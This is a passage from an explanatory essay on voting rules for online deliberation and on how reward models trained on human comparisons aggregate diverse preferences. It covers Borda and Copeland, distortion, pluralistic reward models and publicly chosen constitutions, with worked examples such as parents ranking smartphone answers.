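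That is a good argument for protecting 300 parents out of 1,000. It is weaker for a group of 30, which would have the same power to block a statement. *Bridging Systems* (2023) warns that adversaries are likely to use fake accounts to influence bridging algorithms. On a platform that finds its groups from the votes, enough fake accounts voting alike could form a group with this power. The paper also acknowledges that its formal account of bridging leaves out material causes of division, such as economic inequality and historical injustice. A bridging rule can let people who benefit from an injustice block statements that call for ending it.

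A group's veto power can instead grow with its size. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) recommends the "proportional veto core", an idea from the early 1980s. A coalition of 30% of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it and those alternatives make up more than 70% of the options. For a coalition of 3%, they must make up more than 97%.

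Chooi and colleagues illustrate the proportional veto with a language model that writes 99 neutral summaries and one that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral summaries as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insulting one, it wins under the Schulze method, the majority-based voting rule in the Habermas Machine. Under the proportional veto, any coalition of more than 1% of voters that prefers all the neutral summaries can block the insulting one. But a coalition's power depends on which other statements are in the pool, so voters have to accept the pool as fair.

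To apply the rule, a platform can draw statements at random, then ask randomly chosen people, one at a time, to strike out their least favourite of those remaining until only one is left. The number of statements required doesn't depend on the size of the population. For a tolerance of 10 percentage points and 95% confidence, the formula in the paper gives nearly 10,800 statements. Nobody could read that many, so at this scale the method would have to rely on predicted preferences. Chooi and colleagues tested it on preferences simulated by ChatGPT.

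### Slates

A platform can publish a slate of statements, with different people supporting different ones, instead of looking for one statement that everyone can accept. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* argues that a democratic selection may have to include niche items, because they can be minority voices or disruptive new ideas. Bridging rules tend to remove such items.

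One way to choose a slate W is to maximise its coverage:

coverage(W) = share of people who approve of at least one statement in W

For a slate of two, this picks statements 1 and 3 from the phone consultation. At least 95% of parents approve of one or the other, since 95% of group A approves of statement 1 and 95% of group B approves of statement 3. Statements 1 and 2 can cover at most 94%, and statements 2 and 3 at most 86%. The slate leaves out statement 2, the bridging winner, because it adds too few people whom statements 1 and 3 don't already cover.

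A more general standard is justified representation, which Aziz and colleagues introduced in 2017 for electing committees. If n people choose a slate of k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement has a claim to representation. The slate meets this standard if at least one person in every such group approves of a statement on it.

The standard requires only one satisfied member per group, but it also applies to the group's other members. If n/k or more of them approve of nothing on the slate, they form a group themselves, and the slate must include a statement that at least one of them approves of.

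With two places for 1,000 parents, a group needs 500 members to have a claim. Every pair of the three phone statements meets the standard, because each pair leaves fewer than 500 parents without a statement they approve of. With five places, a group needs only 200 members. Suppose the slate consists of statement 1 and four near-copies of it that the same people approve of. In group B, 285 people approve of statement 3, and at most 60 of them also approve of statement 1. That leaves at least 225 people who approve of statement 3 but of nothing on the slate. This is more than 200, so the slate fails the standard.

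### Fair slates from incomplete votes

Checking a slate this way requires knowing which statements the same people approve of, but most people have voted on only a few. Halpern and colleagues studied whether a platform can guarantee justified representation from such incomplete votes.

In their simplest hard case, half of the people approve only of statement X, and the other half approve only of Y and Z. A slate of two must include X to represent the first half. But all three statements have 50% approval, so approval totals can't distinguish X from Y and Z. To identify X, the platform needs people who vote on at least two of the three, because only their votes can show that Y and Z have the same supporters and X shares none with them. If the platform doesn't know which three statements matter and decides in advance who votes on what, its assignments have to cover a large share of all possible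 pairs. The 197 statements in Taiwan's Uber consultation form 19,306 pairs.

Larger slates are much harder, because some statements look alike even in votes on pairs or bigger sets. Halpern and colleagues proved that, for some slate sizes, if a platform fixes its questions in advance, the number of raters it needs grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the raters needed by about 2,000.

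The number becomes manageable if the platform uses earlier votes to choose its questions. The method scores a slate by giving each person one point for the first statement on it that they approve of, half a point for the second, a third for the third, and so on. The platform starts with any slate and asks new participants to vote on its statements and some others. It then adds the outside statement that would raise the average score most and removes the one whose removal would lower it least. It repeats this until no addition would raise the average by at least 1/k of a point.

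A slate that passes this test must provide justified representation. If a group of n/k people all approved of some statement but of nothing on the slate, adding that statement would give each of them a full point. The average would rise by at least 1/k, so the method wouldn't have stopped.

Halpern and colleagues proved that the number of raters needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements when the slate size is fixed, but rises steeply as the slate gets larger. On data from Polis and Reddit, the method found slates that approximately met the standard, even when there were few raters and each voted on a small fraction of the comments. The proof assumes that the raters are a random sample, but volunteers in an open consultation are not a random sample.

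Polis already adapts which comments it shows, favouring those that are new, help to place participants on the opinion map, or may build consensus, according to the original paper on the platform (Small et al., 2021). To guarantee a representative slate, the same mechanism would need a different goal.

### Generative social choice

All these rules choose among statements that already exist. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) extends proportional representation to statements that nobody has written yet. Its method uses a language model to answer two kinds of query. In a discriminative query, the model predicts how well a given statement captures a given person's view. In a generative query, the model receives a set of people and a number r, and tries to write a new statement that the r-th most satisfied person in the set likes as much as possible.

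With 100 people and a slate of five, each statement should represent 20 people. The method works as follows:

1. A generative query produces the statement that the 20th most satisfied person likes as much as possible.
2. Discriminative queries identify the 20 people who like it most.
3. The statement joins the slate, and those 20 people leave the pool.
4. The method repeats these steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

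The guarantee is called balanced justified representation. The method chooses k statements to represent n people and assigns an equal number of people to each statement. The guarantee fails if some group of n/k people would all rate the same possible statement at or above some level, and all rate their assigned statements below that level.

The proof considers the first member of such a group to leave the pool. Just before then, the whole group was still there, so the generative query could have returned the statement they all like. The statement it did return must therefore have satisfied everyone who left with it, including that member, at least as well.

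This guarantee covers every possible statement, not just those on a list, but it assumes that the language model can read about everyone at once and answers both kinds of query perfectly. Fish and colleagues proved that no method can give the guarantee if each generative query covers slightly fewer than n/k people. If opinions have enough structure, such as when they vary along only a few dimensions, queries about random samples are enough, and the sample size doesn't depend on the population's size. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also titled *Generative Social Choice*, extended the theory to imperfect queries and to slates with a limit on total length.

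In August 2024, for a later version of their paper, Fish and colleagues tested the method on American opinion about abortion. They asked 100 people to describe their views and rate five example statements. When GPT-4o predicted ratings that the researchers had hidden from it, its average error was 0.93 on a seven-point scale. It was worse at finding people who could agree on a statement, so the researchers used a clustering program to group people and had GPT-4o write a statement for each group. Three of the five final statements were clearly in favour of abortion rights and one was clearly against. The fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported keeping it legal in cases of special hardship.

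A new sample of 100 people then rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 people to each statement to maximize the average rating. Of the 100, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well".

Much of this success probably comes from having five well-written statements and assigning people to them after seeing their ratings. When GPT-4o read all the responses and wrote five statements at once, 78 people gave one of the top two ratings to the statement they were assigned in the same way. The method's advantage was larger among the people each slate served badly. The researchers also looked for groups whose members would all have been better served, in the sense of the guarantee, by a statement from the other slate. The largest such group had five people for the method's slate and nine for GPT-4o's, both well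 below the 20 needed to break the guarantee. However, this check covered only five alternative statements for each slate.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues recommend a vote on the finished slate alongside statements that participants wrote. Organisers would adopt the slate only if no large enough group preferred one of those statements to it. The vote could therefore stop a bad slate that resulted from a prediction error.

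## What does one reward model trained on everybody's comparisons represent?

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, one reward model trained on everybody's choices between pairs of answers ranks the answers by Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to a rival, averaged over all its rivals.

Suppose 100 parents compare three answers to the question of whether a twelve-year-old should have a smartphone: yes, with limits (A), wait a few years (B), and wait until eighteen (C). Sixty rank them A, B, C, and the other forty rank them B, C, A. They all vote carefully, and every pair comes up equally often.

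| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

B comes first, although 60% of the parents put A first and A beats each rival by 60 to 40.

Training produces this order because it adjusts the scores until no small change would make the recorded votes more probable. At that point, the model's predictions for each answer y add up to the same total as the real votes:

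Σ_z σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z P(y preferred to z)

Here z runs over the answers compared with y, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry model. The right side is the total in the table. The left side increases with r(y), so an answer with a higher total gets a higher score.

For these votes, B scores 0.31 points above A, and C scores 1.24 points below A. The model therefore predicts that 42% of parents prefer A to B, 78% prefer A to C and 82% prefer B to C. The real figures are 60%, 60% and 100%. Each prediction is off by about 18 points, but the errors cancel out when each answer's percentages against the other two are added together.

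Halpern and colleagues note in their survey of social choice and AI alignment that Ernst Zermelo published the same equation in 1929, in a paper on scoring tournaments. Siththaranjan and colleagues later explained what the equation means when the votes come from people who want different things.

B has some claim to win, since no parent ranks it last and forty rank A last. The survey describes Borda as rewarding broad acceptability over the support of a narrow majority. Critics reply that it favours bland answers, and they make the same objection to bridging rules.

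### The winner depends on the rivals

B leads because everyone prefers it to C. If C weren't on the list, A would win by 60 to 40.

Whoever schedules the comparisons can produce the same effect without changing anyone's opinion. If raters never compare B with C, training puts A first and gives B and C equal scores, although every parent prefers B to C. B overtakes A once raters see the B and C pair more than a third as often as each of the other two pairs.

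The theorem assumes unlimited votes, equally frequent pairs and a separate score for every answer. The survey gives a more general version in which some answers appear more often than others, and comparisons with those answers count for more. In AI training, a language model usually writes the answers, so an answer's score depends on how it compares with the answers the model tends to write.

Language models also tend to write the same answer many times in slightly different words. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer A to D, and 80% prefer B to D. If we score each answer by adding up its shares, A leads B by 1.3 to 1.2. But if the model writes D in three almost identical versions, B leads A by 2.8 to 2.7.

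A remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, described in the survey, weights each answer by the share of the space of possible answers that is closer to it than to any other candidate. The three versions of D then split the weight that a single version would have had. This requires no extra votes, but the developer has to define which answers are close. An embedding that places "wait until fourteen" and "no need to wait until fourteen" close together would reduce the weight of both, even though they are opposites.

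Raters can also exploit the rule. The sixty parents could help A by pretending to prefer C to B. The totals would then be 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, so A would win. But if the forty foresaw this, they could pretend to prefer C to B as well, since they like C better than A. C would then win with 1.4, even though every parent prefers B to C. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn of this incentive to misreport, but a paid annotator who judges thousands of unrelated answers has little reason to act on it.

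### Training on majority labels

Voting theorists call A a Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the other answers. Many people would expect a fair rule to pick such an answer whenever there is one, but standard training doesn't always do so.

*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposed a small change, in which the developer keeps only the majority's choice when several raters compare the same two answers. Training then ranks answers by how many rivals they beat, which is the Copeland rule. In the example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none.

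If every rater's full ranking is available and every answer has its own score, this method ranks one answer above another whenever everyone prefers it. Under the same conditions, it also ranks first any answer that most people put first, and any Condorcet winner (an answer that beats every other answer in a head-to-head majority vote). When the majority's choices form a consistent ranking, the model reproduces it.

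This remedy requires the developer to pay several raters for each pair and then discard the size of the majority, so a 51% preference becomes indistinguishable from a unanimous one. That makes it an odd choice for anyone worried that training ignores minorities.

Majority choices don't always form a ranking, either. If a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, and the three answers tie under the Copeland rule.

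Xiao and colleagues also suggest why ordinary preference training works well in practice. Developers usually pay for only one label per pair, so that label is automatically the majority, and standard training already gives the same result as the Copeland rule. But this makes training consistent only with the collected labels, which may not reflect the population. If the developer asks one randomly chosen parent about each of the three pairs, A wins both of its comparisons 36% of the time and B wins both of its own 40% of the time. In the other 24% of cases, the labels form a cycle and all three answers tie. A real reward model also learns from single votes on many similar prompts, which probably brings it back towards Borda. Xiao and colleagues call the consistency of current practice "largely incidental".

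### When all answers share the same parameters

A real reward model computes every score from features of the text, using the same parameters throughout, rather than storing a separate score for each answer, so it can score answers that no rater has seen. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, called linear social choice. Each answer is a fixed list of numbers x, such as an embedding, and its reward is the inner product θ · x. Training can change only the parameters θ.

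This limits the possible rankings. Suppose the only feature is how long the child has to wait, with A at 0, B at 1 and C at 2. A positive θ gives the ranking C, B, A and a negative θ gives A, B, C. The other four rankings are impossible, including the one that forty of the parents hold. The Borda result no longer applies. Trained on the parents' votes, this model puts A first, whereas a model with free scores puts B first.

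Ge and colleagues proved that a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, or any of a wide class of similar losses, can rank one answer above another even when every rater prefers the second. The trained reward can also contradict the majority's votes when those votes form a consistent ranking. Both failures can occur even when the features are rich enough for a linear reward to fit each rater's own ranking.

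A reward model can contradict a unanimous preference because training fits one θ to all the comparisons. If two answers have nearly the same features, changing their order barely affects the total loss. Comparisons between very different answers affect it much more, and fitting those can reverse the order of the two similar answers.

When the reward has to be linear, the Copeland rule can also contradict unanimous preferences. Ge and colleagues showed that no rule that uses only the majority's choice on each pair can guarantee to respect them. Their own method fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, adding an answer only if some linear reward can still produce the ranking without contradicting a unanimous preference.

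*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) reports that a more flexible formula doesn't solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy found the same failures in rewards that are polynomials of limited degree. If the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly, the learned reward respects unanimous preferences but can still violate majority preferences.

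In October 2026, Nasipuri and colleagues asked how far a reward has to depart from the linear formula to avoid these failures. They gave each answer c its own correction:

r(c) = θ · x_c + ε_c

With θ = 1, for example, a correction of just over one point for B makes the forty parents' ranking B, C, A possible. An optimisation program finds the smallest total correction that satisfies every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as cycles allow. It works for any features and any set of votes.

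The corrections exist only for answers that raters have compared, so they cannot be applied to new ones. A second program therefore also penalises θ for each comparison it gets wrong without the corrections. On a dataset of deliberations that records each annotator's votes, the resulting linear reward violated unanimous and majority preferences 16% less often than one from ordinary Bradley–Terry training.

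The theorems prove that such failures are possible, but not that they are common. They also apply to a linear model with fixed features, which the survey treats as a convenient special case, whereas developers often retrain the whole network, which changes the features. Still, the results mean that we can't defend standard training by assuming it at least gets unanimous preferences right.

### Distortion

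Even a rule that counts every vote as intended can choose an answer that does people little good, because votes don't show how much each voter cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants that could mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 20% of users have low incomes and would each gain 20 points from the information, while the other 80% would each lose one point because of the inconvenience. Mentioning the grant would give an average gain of 3.2 points, but 80% of users would vote against it.

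Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking of answers by average benefit from anonymous comparisons, however many there are. Standard training does recover it if the differences between people follow the same random pattern for every answer. That condition fails here because users differ far more over the information about the grant than over most answers. The researchers warn that weighting votes by intensity would favour whichever group had the most extreme preferences.

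Distortion measures the worst possible loss. It is the average benefit of the best answer divided by that of the chosen answer, for whichever population consistent with the votes makes this ratio largest. With a distortion of 5, the chosen answer may provide as little as a fifth of the best answer's average benefit. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) applied this idea from the study of elections to preference training.

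The bounds depend on how reliably people pick the answer they like better. If each person's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1, the chance of preferring x to y is

1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

where u is the person's benefit and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, proved that Borda and Copeland both have a distortion of at most

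β(1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

An earlier bound for Borda grew with the square of β. The new bound is nearly exact when β is large, because each rule's distortion comes close to β for some populations. The bound for a method called a maximal lottery is half as large as the new one.

| β | Correct choices when the gap is as wide as possible | Bound for Borda and Copeland | Bound for a maximal lottery |
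|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5.1 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10.0 | 5.0 |

The guarantee gets worse as raters get more reliable, because inconsistent choices are the only sign of mild preferences in this kind of data. Raters who never make mistakes vote the same way whether they care a little or a lot. These bounds don't hold if some raters are careless about questions that matter a great deal to them.

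Alipour and Goyal found that rules that use only raters' first choices do worse. If a developer picks a random rater and uses that person's favourite answer, distortion grows in proportion to the number of answers.

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for giving each answer, chosen so that no other set would win more than half of the comparisons against it. For a perfect three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time. Nash learning from human feedback is a training method based on the same idea. It trains a language model against copies of itself, using a model that predicts which of two answers people prefer instead of scoring each answer. Gölz and colleagues proved that when each rater makes only one comparison and β is large, no method can have a noticeably better worst case than Nash learning. Nash learning's worst-case guarantee still holds with the usual penalty for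 moving too far from the original language model.

If there is a Condorcet winner, though, a maximal lottery always picks it. All 100 parents would get answer A, as they would under the Copeland rule, so halving the worst-case loss doesn't give the minority any share of the answers.

Asking each rater for slightly more information would help. According to the survey, two comparisons per person are enough, under certain assumptions, to identify the types of rater and how common each one is. Choosing the best of three answers is also more informative than choosing the better of two, and the time a rater takes to decide may indicate how strong their preference is.

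### A range of scores

The cheapest alternative uses the same anonymous comparisons. In the distributional method that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed, a reward model outputs an average μ and a spread s for each text, and the chance that people prefer a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version divides the scale into steps and gives each step a probability.

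In a test on helpfulness and harmlessness votes, the text itself accounted for 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes, 77% for the harmlessness votes and only 53% for the mixture. These figures are for the version with an average and a spread.

They also tried to use the range to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. Each reward model compared a safe answer with a harmful one. The cautious versions scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its average.

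| Reward model trained on the mixture | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Steps | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Steps, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a range of scores gave no protection by itself. The improvement came from the caution, which penalizes any answer that scores very low on either of the two goals. This caution is sensible when low scores represent harm, but when they represent a minority's values, it lets a small group block an answer, as max-min agreement does.

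The method doesn't guarantee that the range matches the distribution of opinion. The formula also treats the scores of two answers as independent, so the model doesn't learn whether the people who like one answer are the ones who dislike the other. A developer can use the model to find divisive answers but not to identify who likes or dislikes them.

### A calibrated set of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models, each with a consistent ranking. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2025) calls a weighted set of models pairwise calibrated if, for any two answers, the combined weight of the models that rank the first higher equals the share of people who prefer it. For the parents, two models are enough. One ranks the answers A, B, C, with weight 0.6, and the other ranks them B, C, A, with weight 0.4.

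The method trains on the percentage of raters who chose each answer, so the researchers used only datasets with more than one judgment per pair. This requirement excludes most of InstructGPT's comparisons. The method doesn't need a record of who cast which vote.

The researchers proved that the number of models needed depends on the error a developer will accept, not on the size of the population. Halving the average squared error requires at most about twice as many models. A developer can also remove models that represent extreme views with only a limited loss of accuracy. But finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, even for one prompt. In practice, the researchers train one model, then train each new model on the disagreement that the earlier ones leave unexplained.

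The experiments used sets of up to eight models, each based on Llama 3 8B, and four datasets, three with human votes and one with simulated votes. On prompts held out from training, sets of two to four models matched the vote percentages better than any single fixed ranking could, and improvement levelled off at about six models.

A single fixed ranking is easy to beat. For the parents, the best fixed ranking has an average squared error of 0.107, because it treats every 60:40 split as 100:0. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which also gives probabilities, has an average squared error of 0.031 across its three predictions for the parents. Comparing the set with a fixed ranking is fair if the finished chatbot always gives the highest-scoring answer, but it doesn't show that the set predicts disagreement better than an ordinary reward model does.

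Calibration also can't show which groups exist. Suppose half the parents rank the answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 50:50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Nobody in the first population ranks B first, but half of the second does. A set that fits one population fits the other equally well, so a user who asks for one of its perspectives may get one that nobody holds.

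Each model added to the set requires more training, and the full design fine-tunes a separate chatbot for each one. The system can then show all the chatbots' answers, pick the one that suits the user, or choose one at random according to the weights. Halpern and colleagues concede that a neutral answer may be better than any of these for highly contested questions.

### Answers in proportion to their supporters

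*Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to give different answers with different probabilities. Ideally, each answer would appear in proportion to the share of people who rank it first, so the parents would get A 60% of the time and B 40%. This isn't always possible, because two populations can make identical comparisons and still have different first choices, as in the previous example.

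The comparisons do set a limit, however. Everyone whose favourite is A must prefer it to every rival, so A can't have more supporters than its lowest share in any comparison. Call this limit u. The method gives each answer y the probability

π(y) = u(y) / Σ_z u(z)

with the sum running over all the answers. For the parents, the limits are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C. They add up to 1, so the method recovers the exact proportions. In the ambiguous example, all three limits are 0.5, and each answer gets a probability of one third.

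Every group is guaranteed at least 1/Σu of its proportional share for its favourite answer. The fraction is two thirds in the ambiguous case, where a group of 50% gets its answer 33% of the time. A developer can calculate the fraction from the votes without knowing the real groups.

The method also gives the parents less reason to lie. If the sixty pretended to prefer C to B, the limit for C would rise from 0 to 0.4, and the probability of A would fall from 60% to 43%. A group with a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite above (1 + w)/2 by lying, if everybody else's votes stay the same.

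Kim and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee every group a share and also always choose a Condorcet winner. They added a setting that gradually shifts their method from the first goal to the second, and tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Standard training's choices beat a randomly selected film 78% of the time, but some groups had no chance of getting their favourite. The proportional method's choices beat a randomly selected film 60% of the time, and every group got at least 49% of its proportional share.

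The results for language models are weaker. The researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on votes that another model had simulated for two groups, and compared the new method with direct preference optimization (DPO). The worst-off group's share rose from 0.52 to 0.54 of the proportional level in one test and hardly changed in the second. In the third, DPO did better, with 0.80 against 0.75. The new method also needs two rounds of training and more computing power.

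Perfect proportionality would amount to picking a random rater and using their favourite answer. This method would never choose a compromise that everybody ranks second, and its distortion grows with the number of answers.

### One reward model per rater

The remaining approach distinguishes between raters during training and combines their preferences afterwards. It needs several votes per person and a record of who cast each vote. Training a full reward model for each person would take far too much data, so the models share most of their parameters.

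PAL (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is an ideal-point model, like the one Blair and colleagues used to predict votes. It represents each rater's ideal point as a mixture of a few prototypes that all raters share, so to add a new rater it has to learn only that person's mixture.

Low-rank reward modelling mixes scores instead of ideal points. It learns a small number of basic reward functions, v₁ to v_K, and represents rater n by K weights:

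R_n(y) = w_n1 · v₁(y) + … + w_nK · v_K(y)

These are latent factors again, with the basic reward functions computed from the text. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new rater's weights. Most raters in Community Alignment made more than ten, so such data already exist. There are also mathematical guarantees on how the error depends on the number of raters and examples.

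Freedman uses such models as a jury. A language model writes several answers, each juror's reward model ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. With perfect models of the 100 parents, Borda would still choose B, but the Copeland rule and instant-runoff voting would choose A. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly eliminates the answer with the fewest first places. Freedman mainly uses this rule because near-copies of an answer don't change its result. The developer has to name the rule, so others can inspect it and object to it.

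The chosen rule's guarantees hold for the jury only if the predicted rankings are right. Every request also takes more computation, because the language model has to write several answers and the jury has to rank them.

Freedman's main reason for modeling raters separately is that values change. A developer can ask new people a few questions from the original set, estimate their weights and add them to the jury without retraining everything. But the basic reward functions stay fixed, so if people start to disagree about something the original raters never disagreed about, there may be no set of weights that represents the disagreement.

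Freedman tested the system on simulated raters from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, giving each rater weights on moral concerns such as care, equality and authority. Both the make-up of the jury and the voting rule could change the outcome substantially. Because the raters were simulated, the test doesn't show how well a jury of reward models would represent real people.

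## What happened when such votes were used to shape language models?

In 2022 Google DeepMind tested whether predicted preferences could help a group agree. For *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, people in Britain wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model with 70 billion parameters drafted several consensus statements from the opinions of everyone in a group. A reward model then predicted how much each member would like each draft. A welfare rule combined these predictions into a score for each draft, and the draft with the highest score was selected.

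Participants preferred the winning drafts to statements from an ordinary prompted language model more than 70% of the time, and to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time. A model with the same fine-tuning but no final ranking did significantly worse, so part of the success came from the predicted preferences and not just from better writing. When the researchers secretly withheld some members' opinions from the model, those members were more likely to disagree with the result, so the drafts did depend on what each person had written.

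The comparison with a prompted model is out of date because it used a language model from 2022. Current models are much better at following an instruction to write a fair compromise, so the margin would probably be smaller today.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues published in 2024, added a second round. After the predicted election picked a draft, the group members criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write new drafts and held another predicted election. In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were other participants, not trained professionals, so this was a fairly weak test. People's opinions also moved closer together during the process, and the same happened in an online citizens' assembly with a representative British sample.

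Both systems write one statement for one group, and a person can reject it immediately. Researchers have also tried two ways of using votes to change how a chatbot answers everyone. One is to train the model directly on the votes. The other is to use the votes to choose written rules, then train the model on those rules.

### Training on the ratings themselves

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues trained models directly on ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five AI responses to prompts about gender and rated each response on five qualities: toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Each of the 27,375 ratings was a vote on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

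The responses came from a model without safety training. For some, the researchers told the model to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy or as an empathetic person. About three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings 85% of the time.

Some of the disagreement was between demographic groups. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they probably describe odds rather than distances on the five-point scale. People in the same group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity within each group was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

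Ali and colleagues then trained seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on different versions of these data. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers for toxicity and emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time. The table shows how much each choice changed the average score.

| Choice | Comparison | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | Liberals instead of conservatives | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
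| Raters | White instead of Black participants | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Raters | Women instead of men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Rating scale | Five points instead of two | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| Disagreement | Every rating instead of the majority's | Toxicity | −0.084 |
| Disagreement | Every rating instead of unanimous ones only | Toxicity | −0.203 |
| Training method | DPO instead of GRPO | Toxicity | −0.139 |

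DPO learns from pairs of responses, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. The choice between these methods and the way disagreement was handled each affected toxicity more than whether the raters were women or men did.

The effects of the rater groups are small but consistent across the seven models. Ali and colleagues attribute them to fundamental differences in how groups judge harm and emotional quality. At least for emotional awareness, a simpler explanation may be that some groups grade more generously. Conservatives and Black participants rated the responses higher, and the models trained on their ratings showed less emotional awareness. If raters are content with mediocre responses, training has less to correct, so groups with the same idea of an emotionally aware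 answer could still produce different models. Correcting for each person's general tendency to agree, as Community Notes does, would help separate generosity from values.

### Is disagreement useful, or is more data useful?

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 50% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't discard the information in raters' disagreement.

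The amount of data could explain some of this. There are 5,475 toxicity ratings of 1,761 responses, so keeping every rating gives about three times as much data as keeping one per response. Requiring unanimity leaves only about 250 responses, which may be why that method reduced toxicity by just 0.039. The two-point scale also had less data because it left out everyone who answered "neutral".

A fairer comparison is between methods that reduce each response's ratings to a single rating. Averaging the ratings lowered toxicity by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158 and using only the first person's rating by 0.146. Averaging did nearly as well as keeping every rating, with about a third as many entries. It also did much better than using only the first rating, which resembles OpenAI's practice of having one contractor label most comparisons for InstructGPT. An average is less noisy than one rating,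 and it gives a middling score when raters disagree. Majority voting can't record disagreement this way, and three people using a five-point scale will often have no majority.

This is good evidence for asking several people and averaging their answers, but weaker evidence that keeping disagreement serves minorities. The experiment measured success by GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how toxic the answers were, and a model can become less toxic by this measure without becoming more acceptable to the people whom a majority vote would have overruled. The prompts were also all about gender, and the original responses were unusually bad, so there was much more toxicity to remove than in a current commercial chatbot.

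### A constitution chosen by vote

The second way to use votes is through written rules. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method, developers write a list of principles called a constitution. A language model then compares pairs of responses and chooses the one in each pair that better fits a principle. These choices train the reward model in place of human raters' choices.

For Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues asked the public for the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population in age, gender, income and region, and asked them on Polis how an AI chatbot should behave. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own, which reduced duplicate statements. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements.

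The researchers made several decisions between the votes and the training:

1. They removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and requests that a constitution couldn't fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.
2. They ranked these by Polis's group-aware consensus score. Anthropic's existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took statements from the top of the ranking until they also had 95.
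3. They merged similar statements by hand, so that an idea wouldn't count more because several people had submitted it.
4. They reworded each statement as an instruction. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The cut-off score was 0.723, equivalent to about 85% approval in each opinion group, compared with 84% for the median statement. Many statements just below the cut-off were therefore about as popular as those just above it, and a constitution with 120 ideas would have been equally defensible. Huang and colleagues chose 95 ideas to make the comparison with Anthropic's constitution fair and to reduce the risk that training would fail.

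Rewording a statement as an instruction turns a threshold into a ranking. Someone who agrees that an AI should be respectful may think that most chatbots are already respectful enough, but the instruction favours the more respectful of any two responses, however polite both are. Participants also voted on each statement separately, so they never said what should happen when respect conflicts with frankness, and the language model settled such conflicts during training.

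### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the data, the number of training steps and the random seeds, so the constitution must have caused any systematic difference between the models.

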